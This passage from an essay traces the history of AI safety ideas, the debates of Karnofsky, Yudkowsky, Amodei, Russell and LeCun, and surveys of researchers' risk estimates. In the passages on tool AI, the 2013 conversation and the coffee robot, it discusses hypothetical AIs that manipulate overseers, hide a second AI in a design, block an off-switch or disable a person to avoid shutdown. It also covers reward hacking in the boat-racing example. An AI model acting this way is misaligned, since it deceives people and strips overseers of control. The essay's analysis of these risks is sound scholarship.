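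People found company and an audience on the blogs. Grace wasn't convinced when she first met the group, but she stayed for a few months and argued with them. A sceptical newcomer could have a long argument there, whereas Krueger's colleagues usually changed the subject. In 2014, when most people around her thought the danger was at least a decade away, Grace researched Leo Szilard and the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering to see whether it was worth trying to address risks early.

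People on these blogs also admired those who followed an argument to a strange conclusion. In "Lonely Dissent", a post from December 2007, Yudkowsky wrote that joining other rebels is like wearing black to school, while being the first person to hold an opinion is like wearing a clown suit. A reader who accepted this might come to see being laughed at as a sign of courage. But once thousands of people read the same blog, someone who agrees with it is no longer alone, and disagreeing with it may take more courage.

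Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this culture in a 2024 paper, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes as an ethnography. They examined online forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. According to a summary by Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed worked, they concluded that overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of deciding what is true. The paper begins with an imaginary student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums' advice on careers and ends up building language models at a technology company. People like this student take the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues also found that members relied heavily on trust and reputation, which could lead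 them all to make the same mistakes.

Much of what Ahmed and colleagues describe, including the large grants that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation made in 2022, happened after the field had funding. Their account is therefore better at explaining how the field grew than how twenty people kept going in 2009. We also can't use it to judge whether the community is right, since physics departments also recruit students, give them a reading list and find them jobs.

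### Absurdity and expertise

Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that people call an idea absurd when it doesn't resemble anything they have seen, which makes absurdity a poor guide to the future. Someone in 1901 would have found a description of the internet absurd. He also argued in "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence" that a claim doesn't become false because foolish people believe it. By the same reasoning, anyone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous has to study AI rather than judge by how odd the people who worry about it are.

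Nobody has time to investigate every strange claim, and most people can't judge a technical argument even if they try. A subtly wrong argument may convince a beginner as easily as a correct one. Taillandier and colleagues recount that Holden Karnofsky used this reasoning in 2011 to explain why he wouldn't recommend a grant to Yudkowsky's institute. He agreed with many of its controversial views but said his intuitions didn't matter much, because "I know so little about artificial intelligence research". He found that few of the people better placed to judge endorsed the institute's mission.

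By 2016 Karnofsky had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about the question more than Bostrom or the staff of MIRI. Kruel's interviews support the first point. Nilsson and Franklin knew a great deal about building AI programs, but that didn't make them experts on what a superintelligence would do. The second point is weaker evidence that Bostrom and MIRI were right than it sounds, because people can think about a subject more than anyone else and still be wrong about it.

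Taillandier and colleagues compared how effective altruists claimed expertise in neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat (grown from animal cells), and AI safety. Their study combined three earlier studies with new interviews, including 15 on AI safety. One interviewee said of the people who first promoted these causes that "everybody is self-taught". In the first two areas, these promoters met established specialists, some of whom resented them. The founder of a cultured-meat company complained about people who announced they would form a company but had no answer to "what are your qualifications?"

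AI safety had few specialists, so effective altruists paid to create academic expertise in the field. Taillandier and colleagues argue that the movement presents self-appointed experts as more likely than academics to make morally valuable choices. But they also report a good deal of doubt within the movement, including from a researcher at Bostrom's institute who hoped that the turn towards the long-term future wasn't "the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

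Their findings complicate the case for deferring to AI safety experts today. If people who already believed in the danger chose which researchers to fund, agreement among those researchers is weaker evidence than agreement among people who came to the question independently.

### Is willingness to be unpopular a good sign?

Copernicus was unpopular and right, but his example proves very little because so few unpopular people are right. Suppose 1,000 small groups each warn of a danger that most experts dismiss, and 20 of the warnings are correct. These numbers and the ones below are invented.

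| Groups | Right | Wrong | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Those that carry on despite ridicule | 16 | 784 | 2% |
| Those that explain how the danger works and answer their critics | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| Those whose view later becomes popular | 10 | 10 | 50% |

If 80 per cent of groups carry on whether they are right or wrong, as the second row assumes, a group's persistence gives an observer no reason to believe or doubt it. If cranks are more stubborn than other people, which seems likely, persistence is slight evidence against the group.

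For the third row, suppose that half of the correct groups can describe a clear mechanism and give reasonable answers to objections, but only 5 per cent of the mistaken ones can. Correct groups are then ten times as likely to pass this test. Bayes's rule multiplies the starting odds of 20 to 980 by ten, giving 200 to 980, or a probability of about 17 per cent. Such a group is still probably wrong, but if it is warning about human extinction, a 17 per cent chance that it is right is plenty of reason to investigate.

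The last row shows why histories are misleading. It rests on the assumption that half of the correct views and 1 per cent of the mistaken ones become popular. People remember only the groups in this row, so dissenters seem to be right half the time, when 98 per cent of them were wrong. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Krueger are well known because their view spread. Histories probably leave out someone who spent the same years warning about a different danger, just as bravely and with arguments that seemed just as good. The concern about AI has become popular without any catastrophe to confirm it, and its popularity doesn't prove it correct.

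Defenders can reply that the group has been right about other things, as the essay *The AI people have been right a lot* argues. A good track record is better evidence for the group's view than its courage in holding it, provided that the record includes misses such as Yudkowsky's plan to have a superintelligence running by 2010.

The early researchers did fairly well on the third row's test. Omohundro and Bostrom set out their reasoning in steps that a critic could attack, and Yudkowsky debated Hanson at length. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, later published *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, in which Hanson told his interviewers that "probably now isn't the right time" for their work. Yudkowsky had also abandoned his own plan in 2002, which cranks rarely do. The researchers did worse at making predictions that could soon have proved them wrong, because a theory about what happens after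 machines surpass people is hard to test before then.

### The charge of insularity

Critics think the group's independence from universities weakened its judgement. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes AI safety as a "dynamic, yet insular" community that has developed mainly outside academia, with its own vocabulary and sources of knowledge. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, these researchers avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

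The comments on Kruel's interviews partly support the critics. One reader proposed asking the experts whether they knew about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that LessWrong readers often discussed. Another liked the idea because it would show that Kruel was an insider, and someone else pointed out that even open-minded machine-learning researchers thought AIXI was silly. A remark posted in the comments, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot," suggests that one of the experts had read LessWrong's reaction to the interviews.

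The usual reply is that journals and departments had no place for the work, which is largely true of machine learning. Its leading conferences had no workshop on AI safety until 2016, and the professor who feared for his funding had reason to. People who study AI's present harms make a related complaint. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the journal issue that carried Ahmed's paper, argue that the power and wealth of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish.

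But philosophers were more welcoming. The journal *Minds and Machines* published Bostrom's paper on orthogonality and instrumental convergence in 2012. Yudkowsky mostly wrote for his own readers and seldom submitted anything to a journal. He got serious criticism from Hanson, an economist. But machine-learning researchers were best able to find technical mistakes, and hardly any of them read the arguments closely until about 2014.

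## What changed the minds of sceptics and newcomers?

Several prominent people publicly changed their minds between 2014 and 2023, as the arguments reached more readers. Some had put their earlier views on record, so the evidence doesn't rest entirely on their memories.

| Person | Earlier view | Later view | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | 2012: the Singularity Institute's plan would raise the risk | 2016: AI risk should be a major priority for donors | Experts turned out to have no strong counterarguments |
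| Stuart Russell | 1995: researchers should ask what happens if they succeed | 2014: success could be a disaster | Machines pursue exactly the objective people give them |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2015: people may not control superhuman AI, but it is at least 55 years away | 2023: it may be 5 to 20 years away | Large language models |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2015: the fear owes too much to science fiction | 2023: preventing extinction should be a global priority | ChatGPT and its successors |
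| Yann LeCun | 2019: engineers can build in safeguards | 2023: the same | AI is still far from animal intelligence |

### Karnofsky's tool

Karnofsky already took the subject seriously in 2010, when he told readers of GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the discussion. But he didn't think donating to the Singularity Institute was a good use of money.

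Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, went further and argued that the institute's approach would make a catastrophe more likely. He was more pessimistic about releasing a superintelligent agent than the people he was criticising. Even if the institute built one with a supposedly Friendly goal, and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out first.

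His alternative was to build AI as a tool. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky separated the steps:

- A tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have.
- The tool then explains that action to a person, with its likely results and the alternatives.
- The agent carries the action out.

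Programmers can write software that calculates what to do without writing the part that does it. Karnofsky therefore thought they could build a superintelligent adviser with no wishes of its own and no reason to trick anyone. People could even ask it how to make a safe agent.

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky answered that the explaining step hides much of the difficulty. A plan for curing cancer might be too complicated for anyone to check, so programmers might require explanations that people can understand. The machine would then have to choose its words for their effect on the listener. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself. This satisfies the request, because the disease is gone at no cost, and the prediction was also accurate.

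Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software acts without waiting for a person's approval, as a car's stability control does when it makes a correction.

Each of them was partly right. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it was mostly a tool, since it wrote answers and people decided what to do with them. Companies then gave similar models web browsers, email accounts and permission to run code. Producing an answer and acting on it were separable steps, as Karnofsky had said, but developers joined them because customers wanted the work done as well as explained.

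Karnofsky's other complaint was that hardly any impressive experts endorsed the institute. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn had offered him one endorsement, from a Google researcher who told AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying", but Karnofsky wanted more. He inferred that AI experts had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish, and guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of them.

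Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, announced that he had gone from sceptic to advocate. He gave his reasons at greater length in a personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*:

- In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger, or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it.
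- He skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014 and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead Russell agreed with part of it, the critics seemed unconvincing, and none of them used the argument about tools.
- Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 persuaded him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.
- He learned more about deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and reinforcement learning, in which a system finds out by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and both methods made it hard to see how a system reached its decisions.

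To his credit, he changed his mind when his prediction about how experts would react proved wrong. But the experts' lack of a good reply is weak evidence that the danger is real, because by his own account most of them had never thought about it. His last reason is stronger because it concerns the machines themselves.

Karnofsky also moved less far than "sceptic to advocate" suggests. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the chance of "transformative" AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. Even so, he thought a globally catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely, partly because he expected people to take precautions. Yudkowsky had told him in 2014 that the danger was more likely than not.

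### Five people in October 2013

On 27 October 2013, about halfway between his critique and his reversal, Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser to discuss MIRI's strategy. He brought in Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, with whom he often complained about that strategy. MIRI's summary describes Steinhardt as a graduate student in computer science at Stanford and Amodei as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. MIRI (2014) released a 62-page edited transcript three months later.

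Amodei and Steinhardt already believed there was a problem, but they doubted MIRI's account of what made it hard. Amodei accepted that a paperclip maximiser was possible and thought the whole field would agree if someone explained it properly. Steinhardt thought that giving an AI the right goals was "a pretty real problem".

Yudkowsky said that a project would have to build in safety "from the ground up", because he didn't know how anyone could take a finished, powerful AI and make it Friendly. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later in the process they could add it.

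Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put a hypothetical Google vision system inside a Friendly AI, if it was as good as the human visual cortex but used statistical learning that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky said he would be "basically happy" to, provided that the learning algorithm was well understood and the system only described the world. He was nervous about learned components that chose actions, and most nervous about ones that chose how the AI would rewrite itself. So he didn't think statistical learning was inherently unsafe, at least at the power it had in 2013, and he and Amodei disagreed less than it had first appeared.

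They disagreed more about testing. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose real goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can do this only by making people happy, so it passes 10,000 tests. Once it is powerful enough, it covers everything in tiny smiling faces. He argued that the tests could not guarantee how the AI would behave in this last situation, because it was unlike the earlier ones.

Amodei thought such a machine must have "a very brittle model of the world". Yudkowsky replied that the machine had understood the difference between a smile and happiness all along, and that its programmers had misunderstood the machine. Steinhardt objected that the world changes constantly, so an AI that couldn't cope with change would fail long before becoming superintelligent.

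Amodei suggested that an AI might have to be fairly safe to work at all. Yudkowsky answered that "reality bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad goals. A machine whose model of the world has objects falling upwards will soon fail at everything, whereas one with a bad goal can succeed in achieving it. That seems right, but people can retrain a machine that behaves badly, provided they notice.

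Most of Amodei's suggestions were ways to help people notice when something was wrong, such as having an AI explain its steps and get human feedback on each one. Yudkowsky's response to plans that relied on human oversight was "You're doomed, it will manipulate you." He described an AI that designs a cure for malaria and hides a second AI in the design, labelled as a "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei thought that tools for reading the machine's internal state would catch this, and he called the difficulty of such transparency the "linchpin" of the debate. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason.

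Amodei later worked on both ideas. In 2017 he, Paul Christiano, Shane Legg and others published a method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, and OpenAI used a later version of the method to train ChatGPT. His company, Anthropic, has studied the inner workings of neural networks since its early days.

Yudkowsky was behind on the technology. When he said of neural networks, "They're still there but they lost, right?", Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Steinhardt also doubted that methods based on formal logic would scale up to human-level AI, and later developments have supported him. But Yudkowsky's worry about a learned component choosing actions now applies to nearly all advanced AI, because developers went on to train neural networks to act.

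Near the end, Yudkowsky asked for an AI that has no incentive to stop people switching it off. Steinhardt suggested one that pursues its goal as well as it can but always stops when it receives a signal. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would put a hand over the button to prevent the signal. Steinhardt conceded this but thought other problems had to be solved first.

Amodei and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to get academics interested. Amodei said a plain-English description of a problem was enough, since academics know how to turn a problem into mathematics. Yudkowsky thought he would have to solve between half and four-fifths of a problem before anyone else would work on it.

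On 21 January 2014, Steinhardt also advised Muehlhauser to talk about the safety of autonomous systems, starting with existing ones and moving gradually to more complex ones (conversation notes, MIRI 2014). That way, researchers would not have to accept MIRI's "uncommon views about self-improving AGI". Steinhardt did not accept all of those views himself but still thought the problem was important. Muehlhauser worried that a self-improving AGI was a different kind of problem from a self-driving car, because people could not keep testing the AGI, turning it off and adjusting it.

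### *Concrete Problems*

Two and a half years later, Amodei and Steinhardt followed this advice. With Christiano, Chris Olah, John Schulman and Dan Mané, they wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from a wrong objective or a careless learning process. They thought people could discuss such accidents without bringing in superintelligence. Their main example was a cleaning robot, and three of their five problems closely match the 2013 argument.

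| October 2013 | June 2016 |
|---|---|
| An AI that wants smiles stops making people happy | Reward hacking: a robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its own vision |
| Ten thousand good trials don't cover a new situation | Distributional shift: a robot uses habits from an office in a factory, where they are dangerous |
| People give feedback on each step of an AI's plan | Scalable oversight: a robot has to learn what to throw away without asking about every object |

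The other two were side effects, such as knocking over a vase on the way to a spill, and unsafe exploration, such as trying a wet mop on an electrical socket.

Researchers could now study the problem on a small scale. In December 2016 OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game in which players also earn points by hitting targets. The program steered its boat in circles around a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and the boat caught fire and crashed into others. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players did. Anyone with a computer could check this result, unlike the scenarios Yudkowsky and Bostrom had described.

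Amodei had been right about academics, who took up these problems from descriptions mostly in English. But Muehlhauser's question remained open, because the programmers could stop the boat whenever they liked. The example shows that a system will exploit a badly chosen score, but not whether a more capable one would resist correction.

The paper also covers only accidents, so it leaves out the fear that someone will use obedient AI to seize power. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases and finds the framework incomplete, because real failures also depend on the people and organisations that deploy a system.

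### Russell, a book and a letter

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ended their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) with a section called "What if we do succeed?" They recalled a novel by David Lodge in which someone asks a panel of literary theorists what would follow if they were right, and none of them has considered it. They wrote that AI researchers could be just as confused by the question of what happens if they succeed. By the third edition, the book covered AI risk and Friendly AI in three and a half pages, according to Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky.

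Russell went much further in May 2014, when he, Stephen Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in *The Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They argued that people would prepare if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, but were doing little to prepare for AI.

That November he explained the danger in a comment for the website Edge. If a machine controls many variables and its objective includes only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values when that helps even slightly. For example, a driverless car might be told to cover 20 kilometres in as little time as possible, at any speed up to 200 kilometres an hour. Every increase in speed shortens the journey, so the car drives at 200 and arrives in six minutes, at great risk to its passengers, because the objective doesn't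 include their safety.

Wiener had made the same point in 1960 with his example of a bottle factory. But Russell had co-written the textbook from which many AI researchers learned their subject, and he was telling them that the field's usual aim, a machine that does as well as possible on a fixed objective, was a mistake. In his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, he recalled that by 2013 he was convinced this might be the most important question facing humanity. He did not give a particular AI system as his reason in that book or in 2014, and he seems to have been persuaded by taking his own textbook's question seriously.

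Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. In August Elon Musk recommended it and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Karnofsky's friends in machine learning told him that many of its points were new to their colleagues, although MIRI had been making similar ones for years. Bostrom's clearer writing and his post at Oxford probably both helped, though only the clarity bears on whether he was right.

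In the first days of 2015, the Future of Life Institute, recently founded by Tegmark, Tallinn and others, brought AI researchers and people worried about AI together in Puerto Rico. On 12 January it published an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial, so that AI systems "do what we want them to do". More than 150 people signed at first.

Tegmark wanted the letter's wording to be acceptable to both sides. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who thought talk of catastrophe was giving the field an unfairly bad name, signed alongside people who feared extinction. So did Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who later disagreed completely about the danger. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what any signatory believed, as Karnofsky recognised at the time. It mattered more because it made the subject respectable. Researchers who said that AI needed safety work could now point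 to the most famous people in the field.

### What moved Hinton and Bengio

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton had already voiced much of his concern about AI in a November 2015 *New Yorker* article about Bostrom, although newspapers presented him as a convert in 2023. He told Bostrom that he was "in the camp that is hopeless", because he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. He also said that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he kept doing the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

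He could live with this view because he didn't expect superhuman AI before 2070. In May 2023, aged 75, he left Google so that he could speak freely, and put it 5 to 20 years away, without much confidence. He gave several reasons in interviews that month:

- The brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most about one trillion, yet GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, knew far more facts than any person. He concluded that the models might have a better way of learning than the brain does.
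- Google's model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he had regarded as a test of real understanding.
- Thousands of copies of a model can each study something different and then share what they have learned by exchanging the strengths of their connections. People have to explain things to one another in words.

The first of these is open to doubt, because the models had read vastly more text than anyone could in a lifetime, while a child learns to talk from very little. Hinton's point about copying is stronger, and it doesn't depend on how clever GPT-4 was. It follows from being able to run the same program on many computers, so he could have made it years earlier. He said he came to appreciate it while trying to design cheaper hardware that worked more like a brain and could not be copied so easily.

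Bengio changed more. He had heard the argument from his student David Krueger and answered it with the example of whales. In 2019 he praised *Human Compatible* on its cover as "essential reading if you care about our future", but he didn't change his research. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he at first concentrated on its weaknesses. Within months he decided that machines had more or less mastered language, which he hadn't expected so soon. He told the US Senate in July 2023 that human-level AI, which he and others had thought was decades or even centuries away, might arrive within two decades, or even within a few years.

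In an essay that August, he added a less flattering explanation: researchers look for reassuring arguments because it is painful to think that their own work might be destructive. This account relies on his memory, but it fits the record, since he had praised Russell's book and carried on as before. It also suggests that his earlier dismissal was always weak as expert evidence.

On 30 May 2023 both men signed the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, had organised. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger, whose labmates had once stared at him for saying such things, had suggested keeping it to one sentence so that more people could agree. More than 100 AI professors signed, as did Russell, Norvig, Martin Rees and the heads of OpenAI,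 Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Signatories of this statement committed to more than those of the 2015 letter, because its text explicitly mentioned extinction. They still didn't have to commit to a probability, so someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could sign as honestly as someone who put it at 50.

### Why LeCun did not sign

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had worked on neural networks for as long as Bengio and was looking at the same systems. On the day of the statement, he wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it didn't exist. He thought it was too early to discuss how to make it safe until someone had a basic design for AI as clever as a dog.

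Like Ng and McCarthy, LeCun had said that it was too early, but he also had other reasons for scepticism, which he had debated with Russell on Facebook in October 2019. He argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, and that machines would not have this desire unless someone built it in. Russell replied by describing a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which would have the same reason to resist being switched off as Omohundro's chess robot.

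Suppose a robot gets 1 point for delivering coffee, and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it disables that person first, its expected score rises from 0.99 to 1, so it does this without any wish to dominate anybody.

LeCun replied that only a very stupid designer would leave out a safeguard. He is right about this robot, since any penalty above 0.01 points for disabling people would stop it. He added that engineers could add more safeguards whenever they discovered new kinds of bad behaviour, and that a second AI built to stop a dangerous one would win. But Russell was worried about harms that nobody thinks to penalise. LeCun's answer therefore works only if mistakes are small enough to survive and correct, as they usually are with cars and aircraft. He gave good reasons to expect this of ordinary machines, but fewer for a machine cleverer than its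 engineers.

His doubts about language models have held up less well. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the following year, models were answering such questions easily. This doesn't settle whether he is right about safeguards, which is a separate question.

### What a change of mind is worth

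The risk of losing control can be split into the chance that very powerful AI arrives in a given period and the chance that people fail to control it if it does. If someone puts the first at 10 per cent over the next 20 years and the second at 20 per cent, the overall risk is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent. If a surprising new system then leads them to raise the first estimate to 80 per cent, their estimate of the overall risk rises to 16 per cent, although they have learned nothing about control.

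GPT-4 gave Hinton evidence about how quickly AI was advancing. His judgment on that is highly credible because he had helped invent the methods and had expected slower progress. GPT-4 gave him much less evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence, which he had already doubted in 2015. Bengio had at least taken the argument about control seriously by 2019. So neither man's change of mind adds much support to that argument.

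Russell accepted that argument, and Amodei and Steinhardt accepted parts of it, before there were impressive chatbots, so chatbots can't have swayed them. Because they wrote their views down early, later systems could provide evidence for or against those views. But an abstract argument can persuade clever people and still be wrong, as happened with Yudkowsky's in 1997. The boat that circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing its race is better evidence than Russell's agreement, though it supports a smaller claim.

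The same systems have also reassured people. In November 2023 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in "AI Is Easy to Control" that developers can read and adjust every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do to a human brain, and that training language models to behave well had gone better than the older arguments implied. They put the risk of an AI takeover at around 1 per cent. Newspapers covered the essay far less than they had covered Hinton's resignation, so a list of famous converts probably makes the shift in opinion look more one-sided than it was.

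The converts also did not reach their views independently. Karnofsky gave weight to Russell's agreement and the meeting in Puerto Rico, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy disclosed that he shared a house with Amodei and Christiano and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Bengio had talked to Krueger and read Russell. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion separately. Hinton and Bengio did at least give something up to speak out, and they were warning about technology they had spent their careers building.

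## What did most AI researchers think, from 1972 to now?

Polls are a better guide to what most AI researchers believe than the famous researchers who changed their minds, though few people ran polls before 2011. The first known poll doesn't fit the usual story, in which nearly all researchers dismissed the danger at first and gradually came to take it seriously.

### Sixty-seven computer scientists

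In 1972 Donald Michie put the questions from his Serbelloni questionnaire to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He reported the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature* (Michie, 1973). One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

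Michie gave no exact figures and didn't say how many people skipped the question. Even if all 67 answered, the "negligible" half was only about 34 people. He wrote so little about the poll's method that AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* calls it unclear whether he ran it himself, although Powell's archival work indicates that he did.

The answers are also vague, because "substantial" might mean a 5 per cent risk to one person and a 50 per cent risk to another. The question didn't set a deadline either, and most respondents thought human-level AI was a long way off. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) counted 63 answers about timing, with a median of 50 years, or 2022. Most respondents also expected machine intelligence to enrich human culture.

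Still, nearly half of a group of working computer scientists thought the risk of a takeover was more than negligible. So when Good called in 1970 for an association to study the danger, he was less of an outsider than later histories suggest. His colleagues didn't start one, but that doesn't show they thought he was wrong.

### The panel of 2008 to 2009

The next comparable evidence comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel of about two dozen leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni were members. The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009 and published a short report that August.

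The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about a large-scale loss of control. It thought the public, futurists and science-fiction writers dwelt too much on extreme outcomes, and suggested that researchers explain why they were comfortable. But it wanted more research on how to check the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study how likely it was.

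The panel did not hold a poll. Horvitz chose its members, and the report summarises their discussion without giving the number who disagreed. But it shows that the field's leaders were willing to put their names to views more dismissive than the answers Michie had received.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) offers a possible reason. AI researchers had gained a bad reputation for promising too much, so after the "AI winters" academics became wary of speculating about the future and preferred rigorous results. The timing fits, because Michie ran his poll just before the first of these winters. But this wariness better explains why researchers avoided the subject than why they would think the risk was low. Whatever the reason, the Singularity Institute was trying to persuade a more sceptical profession than Good had faced. Kruel met similar scepticism in his interviews two years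 later.

### What does the 18 per cent mean?

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups, and 170 of the 549 people they contacted replied. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then divided 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

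Respondents gave the last option an average probability of 18 per cent. People sometimes misread this as meaning that 18 per cent of respondents expected a catastrophe. Answers differed widely between the groups.

| Group | Replies | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| People at two AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
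| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 6% |

The largest group had chosen to attend meetings about AGI that Bostrom's institute hosted. The most cited authors are a better guide to the profession, though only 29 of them replied. They gave a figure of 8 per cent, less than half the headline figure, but still far from dismissing the idea as ludicrous, as Pat Hayes had done when Kruel asked him.

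### Etzioni asks when

Etzioni thought that Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a question on his behalf to its 193 fellows, who are among the most respected researchers in the field, and 80 replied. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it.

No respondents chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline stating that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

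Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine in November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom's case doesn't depend on an early date, so a fellow who answered "more than 25 years" might agree with all of it. They also noted that more than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15 per cent or higher.

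Dafoe and Russell were right about the question, and Geoffrey Hinton is a good example of the problem. He told Bostrom that he was in the "hopeless" camp, and only months later he was one of the fellows who let Etzioni name them. If he still held to his distant forecast, Etzioni counted one of the most pessimistic people in the field as evidence that experts weren't worried.

However, their own statistic is weaker than it sounds, because it combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are merely "on balance bad" and comes from the sample that Etzioni had criticised. His poll is still decent evidence that few leading researchers felt any urgency in 2016.

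### Four surveys by Katja Grace

Grace and her colleagues have run the best series of surveys. In 2016 they sent a survey to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. They repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and from 2023 they included researchers from six publication venues instead of two.

One question closely follows Müller and Bostrom's. Respondents suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

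| Survey | Replies | Median chance of "extremely bad" | Want society to prioritise safety research more | Even chance of machines that do every task better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 5% | 48% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 5% | 69% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 70% | 2047 |

The median is the answer of the person in the middle, so half of the respondents gave 5 per cent or more. On this subject the median is usually well below the average, because a minority give very high figures. In 2022 and 2023 Grace also asked directly for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer in 2023 was 5 per cent and the average was 16.2 per cent. Comparing Müller and Bostrom's average of 18 per cent with Grace's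 median of 5 per cent therefore suggests a steep fall in concern that may not have happened.

In the 2023 survey, about 73 per cent of respondents thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. So researchers disagreed much less about whether AI could strengthen tyrants than about whether it could escape human control.

### Did only the worried reply?

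About 85 per cent of the people Grace contacted in 2023 did not take part in the survey. If half of the 2,778 respondents put the risk at 5 per cent or more, the survey directly establishes that about 1,400 of the roughly 20,000 people contacted held that view. The result represents the profession only if those who did not respond hold similar views.

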